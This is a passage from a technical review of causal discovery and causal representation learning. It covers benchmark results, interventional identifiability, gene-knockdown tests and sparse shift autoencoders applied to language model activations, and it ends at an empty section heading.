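The shortcut has not gone away. In a time-series benchmark described in *Composable Causality* (2026), varsortability on the raw data was 0.93. Sorting by variance scored 0.93 there, against 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a time-series version of NOTEARS. (The scores are F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and has a maximum of 1.)

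Standardising the data does not fully solve the problem either. Reisach and colleagues show that in a simulated chain, correlations between neighbours tend to strengthen along the causal order, and standardising does not change this. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, add that one scheme for removing the variance pattern pushes the simulated models closer to violating faithfulness. They also ask why researchers treat the variance pattern as an artefact, when it would identify the graph just as well as non-Gaussian noise does and some real data seem to have it. The challenge is fair, but an analyst who relied on the pattern would still need a reason to expect it in their data.

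### Results when the assumptions may be false

Satisfying the assumptions does not guarantee good results in a finite sample. Kugler and colleagues tested DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM that does not depend on units, on 50 variables and 1,000 samples. Its performance dropped as the noise became closer to Gaussian. Even with clearly non-Gaussian noise, it did worse on random graphs than running FLOP, which finds only the equivalence class, and then picking a graph from that class at random. The random choice did little harm because the classes were small. DirectLiNGAM did better than this approach on chains without colliders, where independences do not determine the direction of any arrow.

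Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, ran a much broader comparison, with 18 methods and 1,200 simulated systems. Some systems are random, some imitate processes such as hospital care or public transport, and some use scientific formulas. These are the average F1 scores of selected methods on observational data:

| Method | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
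| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES (a relative of GES) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause (a pretrained neural network) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

LiNGAM and NOTEARS score about as well as regression in a random order, although correcting their graphs on the random systems took far fewer changes (about 110 and 104 respectively, compared with 218). Most of these systems break LiNGAM's assumptions, and it did relatively best where the functions were linear and additive. The scores therefore don't count against the theorem, but they do show what an analyst can expect without knowing whether the assumptions hold. More data would not help much, since going from 100 to 10,000 samples barely changed either method's score in tests with 30 variables.

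FoundCause ranks first in the table, but its training data may resemble the test systems. Its score fell to 0.21 on 13 real datasets with published graphs, where the best of the 18 methods reached only 0.39. In *TabCausal* (2026), LiNGAM scored 0.13 and NOTEARS 0.16 on 13 real datasets from the same sources. The published graphs come partly from expert judgement, so some apparent errors by the methods may be errors in the graphs.

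### How far the same data can test the assumption

Data can refute these assumptions. If the residuals depend on the predictor whichever variable is the predictor, as with the mispaired geyser data, an additive-noise model with no hidden causes is wrong. The assumption of equal noise variances can also be tested. Peters and Bühlmann simulated ten variables with noise variances between 0.5 and 1.5. With 500 samples and a score like the one GES uses, the equal-variance model scored better in only 1% of runs. When the variances were between 0.8 and 1.2, it scored better in 88% of runs, even though the assumption was false.

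A good fit, however, does not confirm the assumption. In the uniform example, let Y come first, with the same distribution as before, and let

X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2) · M

where M is uniform on [−1, 1] and independent of Y. At Y = 0 this makes X uniform on [−1, 1], at Y = 1 uniform on [0, 1], and at Y = 2 exactly 1. The joint distribution is identical to that of the original model, but the arrow now runs from Y to X. We rejected this direction earlier only because we required the noise to be added, whereas here Y also scales it. If the function may take any form, one can construct a reverse model like this for any two continuous variables.

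Shimizu and colleagues accept that LiNGAM has the same limit, since observational data can reveal some false assumptions but can never fully confirm the true ones. The two models in the uniform example predict the same observational data, but under do(Y = 2), X stays uniform on [−1, 1] in the original model and equals 1 in the reverse model.

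## What experiments add

A single experiment that set Y to 2 would distinguish the two models in the uniform example. Experiments can split larger Markov equivalence classes in the same way, because when an experimenter sets a variable, its effects still respond to it but its causes do not.

### Splitting a class of three graphs

The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z are Markov equivalent. (The diet example has this class, with BMI as X, diet as Y and cholesterol as Z.) Suppose an experimenter randomises one variable and looks at which of the others respond:

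| True graph | Randomise Y | Randomise X | Randomise Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Z responds | Y and Z respond | Neither responds |
| X ← Y ← Z | X responds | Neither responds | X and Y respond |
| X ← Y → Z | X and Z respond | Neither responds | Neither responds |

Randomising Y distinguishes all three graphs, whereas randomising X distinguishes only X → Y → Z from the other two. An experimenter who can run only one experiment should therefore randomise Y, the middle variable.

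Hauser and Bühlmann proved that two graphs are equivalent under a set of experiments exactly when they are Markov equivalent and, for every experiment, have the same skeleton after all arrows into the variables the experimenter sets are removed. For example, an experiment on X leaves both arrows in X → Y → Z but removes the arrow into X from X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. Those two graphs each keep a single line between Y and Z, so they stay equivalent to each other.

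An experiment therefore reveals the direction of every arrow between a variable it sets and a variable it does not set. Those directions can determine others, as in the last step of the PC algorithm. For example, once we know that X → Y, the second arrow must be Y → Z, because Z → Y would make Y a collider, and none of the three graphs has one.

The rule requires each variable to be free of intervention in at least one dataset. Hauser and Bühlmann show why with a two-variable example. If the only data come from an experiment that randomises X, and Y does not respond, then either Y causes X or the two are unrelated. Randomising X removes any influence of Y on X, so in this respect the experiment is less informative than observation. Adding either observational data or an experiment on Y resolves the ambiguity.

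The theorem also assumes that there are no cycles or hidden common causes, and that every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

### Perfect, soft and unknown-target interventions

A perfect intervention cuts its target off from all its usual causes, either by holding it constant, as do(X = x) does, or by assigning its values at random. Researchers can intervene perfectly on the activations of a trained network, but biologists can often use only soft interventions, which leave the target partly dependent on its causes. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018), in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, give the example of RNA interference, which often suppresses a gene only modestly. Even a gene deletion meant to be perfect may fail in some cells.

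A soft intervention can still reveal the direction of an arrow. In the earlier Gaussian example, X and Y both had variance 1 and their covariance was 0.8, which fitted either direction. Suppose that an experimenter adds noise to X and raises its variance to 2:

- If X causes Y, the slope of Y on X stays at 0.8, and the variance of Y rises to 1.64.
- If Y causes X, the variance of Y stays at 1, and the slope of Y on X falls to 0.4.

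This works because changing the mechanism of X leaves the mechanism of Y unchanged. Yang and colleagues represent this idea in the graph by adding a node for each intervention, with arrows to the variables it targets. If a set of variables d-separates a variable from the intervention node, the distribution of that variable given the set is the same with and without the intervention.

The criterion for equivalence is then Verma and Pearl's, applied to the enlarged graphs. If observational data are available, two graphs are equivalent under a set of interventions exactly when their enlarged graphs have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. For the class of three, call the intervention node I:

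| Graph | I points to X | I points to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | No v-structure | I → Y ← X |
| X ← Y ← Z | I → X ← Y | I → Y ← Z |
| X ← Y → Z | I → X ← Y | No v-structure |

The two columns give the same answer as randomising X and randomising Y did. In general, when observational data are also available, soft interventions on known targets identify exactly as much as perfect ones, as Hauser and Bühlmann had conjectured. But this result assumes unlimited data, and detecting the effects of a weak intervention may require a very large sample.

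Without observational data, soft interventions can be less informative than perfect ones. Suppose X causes Y, and there is one dataset from a soft intervention on X and another from a soft intervention on Y. Both the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X differ between the datasets. A model in which Y causes X fits equally well, so the direction is not identifiable. Perfect interventions on X and Y would identify the direction, because X and Y would be independent in the dataset where the experimenter randomised Y.

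Sometimes the experimenter doesn't know which variables an intervention acted on directly. A drug, for instance, may affect several unknown proteins. In the Gaussian example, suppose the variance of X rises to 2, the variance of Y rises to 1.64 and the slope of Y on X stays at 0.8. The simplest explanation is that X causes Y and the drug acted only on X. Y could also cause X, with the drug changing both in a way that happened to leave the slope and the scatter around the line the same. A version of faithfulness rules out this coincidence. But if the drug did act on both variables, normally neither the distribution of Y given X nor that of X given Y would stay the same, and the data would not determine the direction.

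### How many experiments are enough

One way to find direct causes is to randomise one variable while holding all the others fixed, then repeat this with the others fixed at different values. In *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) say this could take 295,245 experiments for ten genes with three levels of expression each, but prove that nine are enough. Fewer experiments are needed because independence tests can condition on a variable in the data instead of holding it fixed in the laboratory.

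More generally, N − 1 experiments suffice for N > 2 variables when each experiment randomises at most one of them. In the proof, the experimenter randomises every variable except one, each in its own experiment. Randomising A removes only the arrows into A, so independence tests still reveal which pairs of the other variables are joined by an arrow. If an arrow joins A and B, it runs from A to B exactly when B responds to A. If the arrow ran from B to A, B could not respond to A by another route, because that would create a cycle. The last variable needs no experiment because every arrow that touches it joins it to a variable that was randomised.

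No strategy can guarantee success with fewer experiments of this kind, even if the experimenter chooses each one based on earlier results. If the experimenter skips two variables that both influence all the rest, the direction of the arrow between those two stays unknown. But this is the worst case. The garden-path graph needs no experiments, and one experiment on Y is enough for the class of three.

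The number of experiments needed falls sharply if each one can randomise many variables at once, independently of one another. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are then enough (rounded down if N is not a power of two). Each pair of variables needs only one dataset in which neither is randomised, to show whether there is an arrow between them, and one experiment that randomises exactly one of them, to show the arrow's direction.

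Eight variables can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for any two variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of them. A fourth dataset, which is observational, shows which pairs have an arrow between them. This method therefore needs four datasets, compared with seven experiments on single variables. For 1,024 variables, it needs 11, compared with 1,023. Practical limits raise the number. If an experiment can randomise at most eight of 64 variables, the paper's formula gives 19 experiments, compared with seven when there is no limit.

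Both results assume faithfulness, no cycles and no hidden common causes. They also assume that the experimenter can randomise any variable, which is impossible for latent variables, and that every independence test gives the right answer. The last assumption is hard to meet in dense graphs, where a test may have to condition on many variables and only a small part of the sample has any given combination of their values. For systems with hidden common causes, the 2012 paper only conjectures that N single-variable experiments or 2 log₂(N) larger ones always suffice to identify the relations among the measured variables.

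### Changes between environments

When nobody can run an experiment, differences between places or periods may provide some of the same information. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that searches for the direct causes of one chosen variable. It assumes that the differences between environments, such as places or periods, do not directly affect that variable. The variable's distribution given its direct causes must then be the same in every environment, while its relation to other predictors may change.

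Suppose that salt intake raises blood pressure, and blood pressure raises strain on the heart:

- Pressure = salt + noise
- Strain = pressure + noise

Both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. Salt intake has variance 1 in region A and variance 4 in region B, and the regions do not differ in any other way. An analyst who doesn't know the graph tries to predict blood pressure from each possible set of predictors:

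| Predictors | Region A | Region B | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance 2 | Variance 5 | No |
| Salt | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Yes |
| Strain | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.83 | No |
| Salt and strain | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

Two sets pass, and one includes strain, an effect of blood pressure. The method therefore keeps only the predictors that appear in every passing set, which here means only salt. If each test wrongly rejects a true invariance at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever it passes, every predictor the method keeps is a true cause. The analyst doesn't need to assume faithfulness or know how the regions differ.

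Because the method is this cautious, it often returns no predictors. If the regions differed only in the noise affecting strain, blood pressure would have the same distribution in both. The empty set would then pass, so no predictor would appear in every passing set.

The problem is more serious when an environment acts directly on the chosen variable, for example because doctors in region B prescribe more blood-pressure medication. The true causes then fail the test. Usually every other set fails too, but in a small sample a wrong set may pass. A hidden common cause of salt intake and blood pressure can also break the invariance. So can fitting a linear regression to a curved relation, because the best-fitting slope then depends on the range of salt intake in each region. Even when the method succeeds, it finds causes of one variable rather than a whole graph. Yang and colleagues note that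 it is not guaranteed to return a graph in the correct equivalence class.

### A test on gene knockdowns

Biologists can now suppress hundreds of genes, one per cell, and measure how the activity of other genes changes. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses two such experiments to test causal discovery methods. One experiment suppressed 622 genes in a line of leukaemia cells (K562), and the other suppressed 383 in a line of retinal cells (RPE1). Each dataset has about 163,000 cells, including about 11,000 with no gene suppressed. Each method takes 80% of the cells as input and outputs a list of arrows between genes.

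Nobody knows the true graph, so Chevalley and colleagues score the arrows against the remaining 20% of the cells. The first score is the average, over all proposed arrows A → B, of how much gene B's activity shifts when an experimenter suppresses gene A. The shift is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. The second score is the omission rate, which is the share of pairs with no proposed path from A to B in which suppressing A still changed B. A good method has a large average shift and a low omission rate.

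These are selected results from the version published as Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*:

| Method | Uses knockdown data | Shift, K562 | Omission, K562 | Shift, RPE1 | Omission, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | No | 0.160 | 18.5% | 0.148 | 13.6% |
| *Sortnregress* | No | 0.161 | 17.1% | 0.157 | 10.8% |
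| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 | 12.2% | 0.123 | 10.4% |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 18.2% | 0.144 | 13.7% |
| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 18.2% | 0.185 | 13.3% |
| SparseRC | Yes | 0.355 | 17.3% | 0.308 | 12.3% |
| Mean Difference, 1,000 arrows | Yes | 0.590 | 16.9% | 0.712 | 12.9% |
| Mean Difference, 5,000 arrows | Yes | 0.442 | 13.4% | 0.384 | 7.8% |

The cleanest comparison is between GES and GIES, Hauser and Bühlmann's extension of GES to interventional data. The knockdowns gave GIES no clear advantage over GES. DCDI-G, which fits neural networks under a constraint against cycles, did only slightly better on shift. *Sortnregress*, a deliberately naive method that sorts variables by variance, ranked above both methods overall without any knockdown data.

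The last three rows come from a 2023 contest that asked entrants to make better use of the knockdowns, and their shifts are far larger. But Mean Difference ranks pairs of genes by how much the average activity of B changes when an experimenter suppresses A, which is almost the same quantity that the shift score measures. If A affects B and B affects C, Mean Difference will tend to list A → C too, and will score well for doing so. Its success shows that the effects of the knockdowns recur in new cells, which is useful for choosing drug targets, but it doesn't show that the method has found the graph. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The CausalBench challenge* that many of the arrows proposed by such methods are probably indirect effects.

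Databases of known gene interactions provide a second check. Mean Difference with 5,000 arrows had F1 scores of 0.17 and 0.24 on the two cell lines, compared with 0.02 and 0.03 for GIES and 0.01 and 0.02 for GES. But this comparison also favours Mean Difference, because the benchmark discards database interactions that do not appear as responses in its own knockdown data.

SparseRC is the only contest method with an identifiability guarantee, which assumes that a few root causes drive most of the activity in each cell. It depends less than Mean Difference on having an experiment for every gene. When the methods were given knockdown data for only a quarter of the genes, SparseRC's shift on K562 fell from 0.355 to 0.321, while the shift of Mean Difference with 1,000 arrows fell from 0.590 to 0.458.

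Results from simulated cells, where the true graph is known, help explain why the older methods gained so little. In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) simulated networks of ten genes and suppressed each gene in turn. They scored the methods with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false arrows. GRNBoost2, which does not explicitly use interventions, scored 0.53. GIES scored 0.76, Mean Difference 0.80, DCDI 0.90, and AVICI, a neural network pretrained on simulated systems, 0.92. So under good conditions, methods that use the interventions do recover more of the graph, as the theory predicts.

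The advantage shrank under more realistic conditions. On 40-gene networks with a few highly connected genes, GIES's score fell to 0.30. Simulated measurement noise sharply reduced the scores of DCDI and AVICI, and Mean Difference then did best on the 40-gene networks.

On real melanoma cells, Mean Difference again tended to score highest, but the methods produced very different graphs. For 40 well-measured genes, the two most similar graphs, from two variants of DCDI, shared only 28% of the arrows that appeared in either. For all 221 suppressed genes, the highest overlap was 4.8%. Real cells also violate several assumptions of the theorems, because genes regulate one another in loops, many relevant genes go unmeasured, and suppression varies from cell to cell. In CausalBench, some methods had to split the genes into smaller groups to finish, so if genes in one group had a common cause outside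 it, that cause was hidden from the analysis of the group.

Some researchers have tried to fill in missing experiments with predicted ones. In *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, adding a model's predicted knockdowns to the real data lowered the omission rates of the best CausalBench methods. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang tested four other predictive models and found that they exaggerate the effects of knockdowns and make the recovered networks worse. A predicted experiment helps to identify a graph only if the model is already right about the intervention's effect.

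## When the causal variables are not measured directly

So far, every variable in the graph except a few hidden causes has had its own column in the data. But a camera filming a robot arm and a row of lights records only pixels, and no single pixel gives the arm's position or a light's brightness. Text and language model activations pose the same problem. The analyst has to recover both the causal variables and the graph that connects them, which is called causal representation learning.

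### Why any remixing fits equally well

Let c stand for the latent variables, which may influence one another, and x for the measured data. The usual model is

x = g(c)

where g, the mixing function, is unknown and turns the latent variables into pixels or words. Most of the theory assumes that g is invertible, so that x contains everything there is to know about c.

One might try to recover c with an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. An encoder turns x into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder reconstructs x from the code. Training reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose this works perfectly and the code is exactly c. Now take any invertible function h, change the encoder so that it outputs h(c), and change the decoder so that it first undoes h. The reconstruction is as perfect as before, because

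g(h⁻¹(h(c))) = g(c) = x

If c contains the arm's position and a light's brightness, h could replace them with their sum and difference. Changing one coordinate of the new code would change both the arm's position and the light's brightness. Both codes give the same reconstruction error, so that error can't be used to choose between them.

### Independence is not enough

One remedy is to require the coordinates of the code to be statistically independent. This works when the mixing is linear and the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, the case solved by independent component analysis (ICA). It fails for Gaussian variables because if c₁ and c₂ are independent and standard normal, so are (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2, and independence cannot distinguish the two pairs.

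When the mixing can be nonlinear, the remedy fails for every distribution. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this result to a construction by Darmois from 1952, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised in 1999. For two measured variables, define

z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Let z be the rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since z is uniformly distributed for every value of x₁, it is independent of x₁, and the two together determine the data. They therefore qualify as independent components even if x₁ is a mixture of several latent variables. The same construction works with almost any other function of the data in place of x₁, so nonlinear ICA has no unique solution without further assumptions.

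Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about disentangled codes, in which each latent variable affects only one coordinate. For any independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many remixings have the same distribution as the originals, although every new coordinate depends on every old one. For example, suppose two independent latent variables are uniform between 0 and 1. One remixing converts each to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotates the pair clockwise by 45 degrees, and converts back. It moves the point (0.50, 0.84) to (0.76, 0.76). Raising only the first latent variable, from 0.50 to 0.84, changes both new coordinates, giving (0.92, 0.50). The new coordinates are still independent and uniform, so no amount of data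 on x would reveal the remixing.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out good models without labels for the true latent variables. The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because it ignores structure in real data that may favour the right solution, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. But an analyst who relies on such structure needs a reason to think it is there.

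When some latent variables cause others, another graph fits any single dataset as well as the true graph does. Each latent variable is a function of noise terms, so x is too. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, observe that one can therefore treat the noise terms as the latent variables, which gives a graph with no arrows.

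### Recovery up to permutation and rescaling

Some ambiguity always remains, but most of it is harmless. The data do not determine how the latent variables are numbered or what units they are expressed in. Theorems in this field therefore establish recovery "up to permutation and rescaling", meaning that the recovered variables match the true ones after relabelling and transforming each one separately, and the graphs match under the same relabelling. The transformation multiplies each variable by a constant in linear models, but can be any smooth, invertible function of that one variable in nonlinear models.

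*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a row of stones that can knock one another over. One model records whether each stone is standing, numbering the stones from the front, and another records whether each has fallen, numbering them from the back, but the two models differ only in notation.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that experiments can't determine the variables' original labels and scales. For every intervention on the original variables, there is an intervention on the relabelled and rescaled variables that affects the same number of them and produces the same data. The analyst therefore can't predict the result of an intervention in the original units. The strength of each arrow is still meaningful if we measure it by how much the joint distribution changes when we cut the arrow and give its target an independent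 copy of the cause instead.

### Auxiliary variables

One way to restore identifiability is to measure an additional variable u, such as the period of a recording, the patient or the country, that changes the distribution of the latent variables. The main assumption is that the latent variables are independent given u. The mixing function must also be the same for every value of u, and u must change the latent distributions strongly enough and in sufficiently different ways. Each latent variable is then identifiable up to a function of itself.

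Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for data that fall into known segments. In segment u, the logarithm of the density of x is

Σᵢ [bᵢ(cᵢ) + λᵤᵢ qᵢ(cᵢ)] + J(x)

where J(x) accounts for how g stretches or compresses space, and only the numbers λᵤᵢ differ between segments. Subtracting the same expression for a reference segment, numbered 0, removes both J and the functions bᵢ. This leaves Σᵢ (λᵤᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(cᵢ), and any rival model must produce the same sum in every segment. If there are more segments than latent variables and they vary enough, these equations force the rival's versions of the qᵢ to be linear mixtures of the true ones. Linear ICA can then separate them, provided the latent variables are also independent overall. In the simplest models qᵢ is the square of cᵢ, so its sign is lost.

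In practice, one can train a network to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled, as in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018). The coordinates that the network learns estimate the latent variables. But the theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent given u, which rules out arrows between them, so recovering a graph requires a different kind of data.

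### Paired samples before and after a change

Brehmer and colleagues consider pairs of images. The first shows a system in its normal state, and the second shows the same system after a random intervention on one latent variable, with the noise terms of the other variables unchanged. The pairs are not labeled with the variable that was intervened on. Because those noise terms stay the same, each pair shows what would have happened in that particular case under the intervention, which is counterfactual information, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy.

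The theorem assumes faithfulness, real-valued latent variables and a smooth, invertible mixing function. Every intervention must be perfect and assign its target a random new value, and every latent variable must be the target in some pairs. Under these conditions, the latent variables and the whole graph are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling.

The proof has two main steps. First, interventions on the arm produce a different set of possible pairs from interventions on a light, so the targets in a rival model that fits the data must correspond one to one with the true targets. Second, the target's new value is independent of everything in the first image. The rival model's version of that variable must also be independent of the first image, so it can't mix in other latent variables.

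Brehmer and colleagues tested the idea on simulated images of a robot arm and lights that can switch one another on. Their model scored 0.97 out of 1 for disentanglement and recovered the correct graph. A similar model that assumed independent latent variables scored 0.34, and its graph had five errors. In separate tests, the method was reliable only up to about ten latent variables. It also performed poorly when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the assumption that the variables are real-valued.

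### One or more interventions per latent variable

Biologists can seldom obtain such pairs, because measuring the gene activity of a cell usually destroys it. They can, however, compare one group of cells with another group that received a treatment. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study such unpaired data when both the latent model and the mixing are linear. In their example, the latent variables follow

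- c₁ = −c₂ + n₁
- c₂ = n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1, and the measured variables are

- x₁ = −2c₁ + 2c₂
- x₂ = 2c₁ − c₂

Substituting the first two equations into the others gives x₁ = −2n₁ + 4n₂ and x₂ = 2n₁ − 3n₂. A second model with two unconnected latent variables, n₁ and n₂, therefore produces the same data. An intervention that changes the variance of c₂ doesn't distinguish the models, because it changes the variance of n₂ by the same amount in both.

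A perfect intervention on c₁ distinguishes the two models. If it replaces c₁ with fresh noise of variance 1, x₁ has variance 8 and its covariance with x₂ is −6. The rival model can't produce both values. Changing the variance of its first latent variable leaves x₁ with a variance of at least 16. Changing the variance of its second can reduce the variance of x₁ to 8, but the covariance is then −7.

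Squires and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, observational data plus one perfect intervention on each latent variable are always enough for identification, and that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case. For N latent variables, this is only one more experiment than the N − 1 that suffice when the variables are measured.

Soft interventions identify as much as perfect ones when the variables are measured, the targets are known and observational data are available, but they identify less when the variables are latent. Suppose that a and b are latent, that b = 2a + noise, and that a soft intervention on b halves the coefficient to 1. The variable b − a depends on a with coefficient 1 before the intervention and not at all afterwards, so the data also fit a model in which the second latent variable is b − a and the intervention was perfect. With one soft intervention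 per latent variable, one can recover only which latent variables are upstream of which, so one can't tell whether a variable that affects another indirectly also affects it directly.

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) extended these results to nonlinear mixing in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, keeping the latent model linear and Gaussian. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also allowed nonlinear mixing, but let the latent model take any form. All the results below identify the latent variables and their graph up to permutation and rescaling, and none requires the analyst to know which variable an experiment targeted.

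| Result | Latent model | Mixing function | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Observational, plus one perfect intervention per latent variable |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear and Gaussian | Smooth and invertible | The same |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latent variables | Any smooth form | Smooth and invertible | The same |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Any smooth form | Smooth and invertible | Two different perfect interventions per latent variable |

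The more general results require extra conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume faithfulness and, with two latent variables, also rule out coincidences between the normal and altered mechanisms. With more than two, the analyst must know how many latent variables there are and which datasets share a target. Buchholz and colleagues require interventions that leave their target random, because holding it constant is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear. They also show that if every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has parents, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

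All these theorems assume at least as many measured variables as latent ones. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) removes this restriction in the linear case, but assumes non-Gaussian noise.

Buchholz and colleagues tested their method on images of balls whose coordinates were the latent variables. With five balls (ten latent variables), the average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.94, and the recovered graph had two errors on average. An ordinary variational autoencoder, which uses random codes, reached a correlation of 0.31. With ten balls, the method's correlation was still 0.89, but the graph had 11 errors.

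### Blocks of variables and coarser graphs

Experimenters often cannot intervene on each latent variable separately. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) prove that even when each intervention may act on several latent variables at once, paired samples are enough to recover a coarser graph whose nodes are blocks of latent variables. Two variables belong to the same block if every intervention affects both or neither.

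Their example has five latent variables. Variable 5 affects 3, and 3 affects 4, while variables 1 and 2 are not downstream of any of these. The available interventions have the following effects:

| Variables targeted | Variables that change | Variables that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Variables 3 and 4 always change together, and variables 1 and 2 always stay the same together, so the blocks are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. The arrows between blocks are identifiable. Variable 5 has its own block even though no intervention targets it alone.

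A second theorem shows that some variables can also be recovered individually. The first two interventions above change the same set of variables, and variable 3 is the only target they have in common. This is enough to recover variable 3 separately from variable 4, but not the arrows that connect variable 3 to the rest of the graph.

Li and colleagues call the coarser graph an abstraction of the true one, because every model that fits the data can be reduced to it. Any finer detail, such as the direction of the arrow between 3 and 4, could differ between models that fit equally well.

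### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. Here x is a text, c lists the concepts that generated it, such as language or tone, and z is the vector of activations the model computes from the text. The aim is to find steering vectors, directions that change a single concept when added to the activations.

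Researchers often look for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which encode an activation vector using a few active features out of many. These autoencoders have no general guarantee of identifiability, and their features can vary between training runs. There may be far more concepts than activations, in which case c can't be recovered from z even in principle.

Joshi and colleagues avoid this by encoding the difference between the activations for two texts. For example, one text might describe a pretty pink round matte frame and the other an ugly grey round metallic one. The texts differ in three concepts (beauty, colour and finish) but not in shape. If activations are a linear function of concepts, z = Ac, then the difference between the two activation vectors depends only on the concepts that changed. The sparse shift autoencoder learns to reconstruct such differences from a code,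 with a limit on the average number of nonzero coordinates in the code. Training doesn't require labels for the concepts or for which ones changed.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- Different combinations of changes in the varying concepts produce different changes in the activations.
- The observed changes cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
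- For any two varying concepts, some pairs of texts change the first but not the second, and others do the reverse. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

The first three assumptions identify the concept changes up to an invertible linear transformation, which is not enough for steering because each learned direction could still alter every concept. Adding the fourth assumption and a sparsity limit equal to the true average number of changed concepts reduces the ambiguity to permutation and rescaling.

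Sparsity helps because remixing the concepts makes the code denser. Suppose half the pairs differ only in language and the other half only in gender. The correct code uses one coordinate for each pair. A code whose coordinates are the sum and difference of the two concepts uses both for every pair, so a limit of one coordinate per pair excludes it.

This argument fails if two concepts always change together. Suppose every pair that differs in formality also differs in length, by varying amounts. The correct code then uses two coordinates for these concepts, but so does almost any remixing of them, so a direction learned for "formality" might also make the text longer. If the two always change in the same proportion, the differences contain only one direction for both, and no method could split them using these data. The theorem allows correlated concepts, as long as some pairs separate them.

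Joshi and colleagues measured recovery by the correlation between learned coordinates and concept labels, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. These are selected results for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. GemmaScope is a collection of standard sparse autoencoders, and the probe is a linear classifier trained on those labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Probe with labels |
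|---|---|---|---|
| Words translated from English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The gain is clearest for correlated concepts in single words, where the theory predicts an advantage. It is smaller on real text and almost absent for refusal. The new method's vectors transferred better. A vector for turning English into French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words for household objects, whereas vectors from standard sparse autoencoders did no better on those words than simple baselines.

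The experiments also depart from the theorem, which assumes that the code has exactly as many coordinates as there are varying concepts. Nobody knows this number for real text, so Joshi and colleagues used as many coordinates as the activations have. When they added coordinates beyond the number of concepts, recovery scores fell substantially while steering became more accurate. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the concepts.

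### Can anyone check the assumptions?

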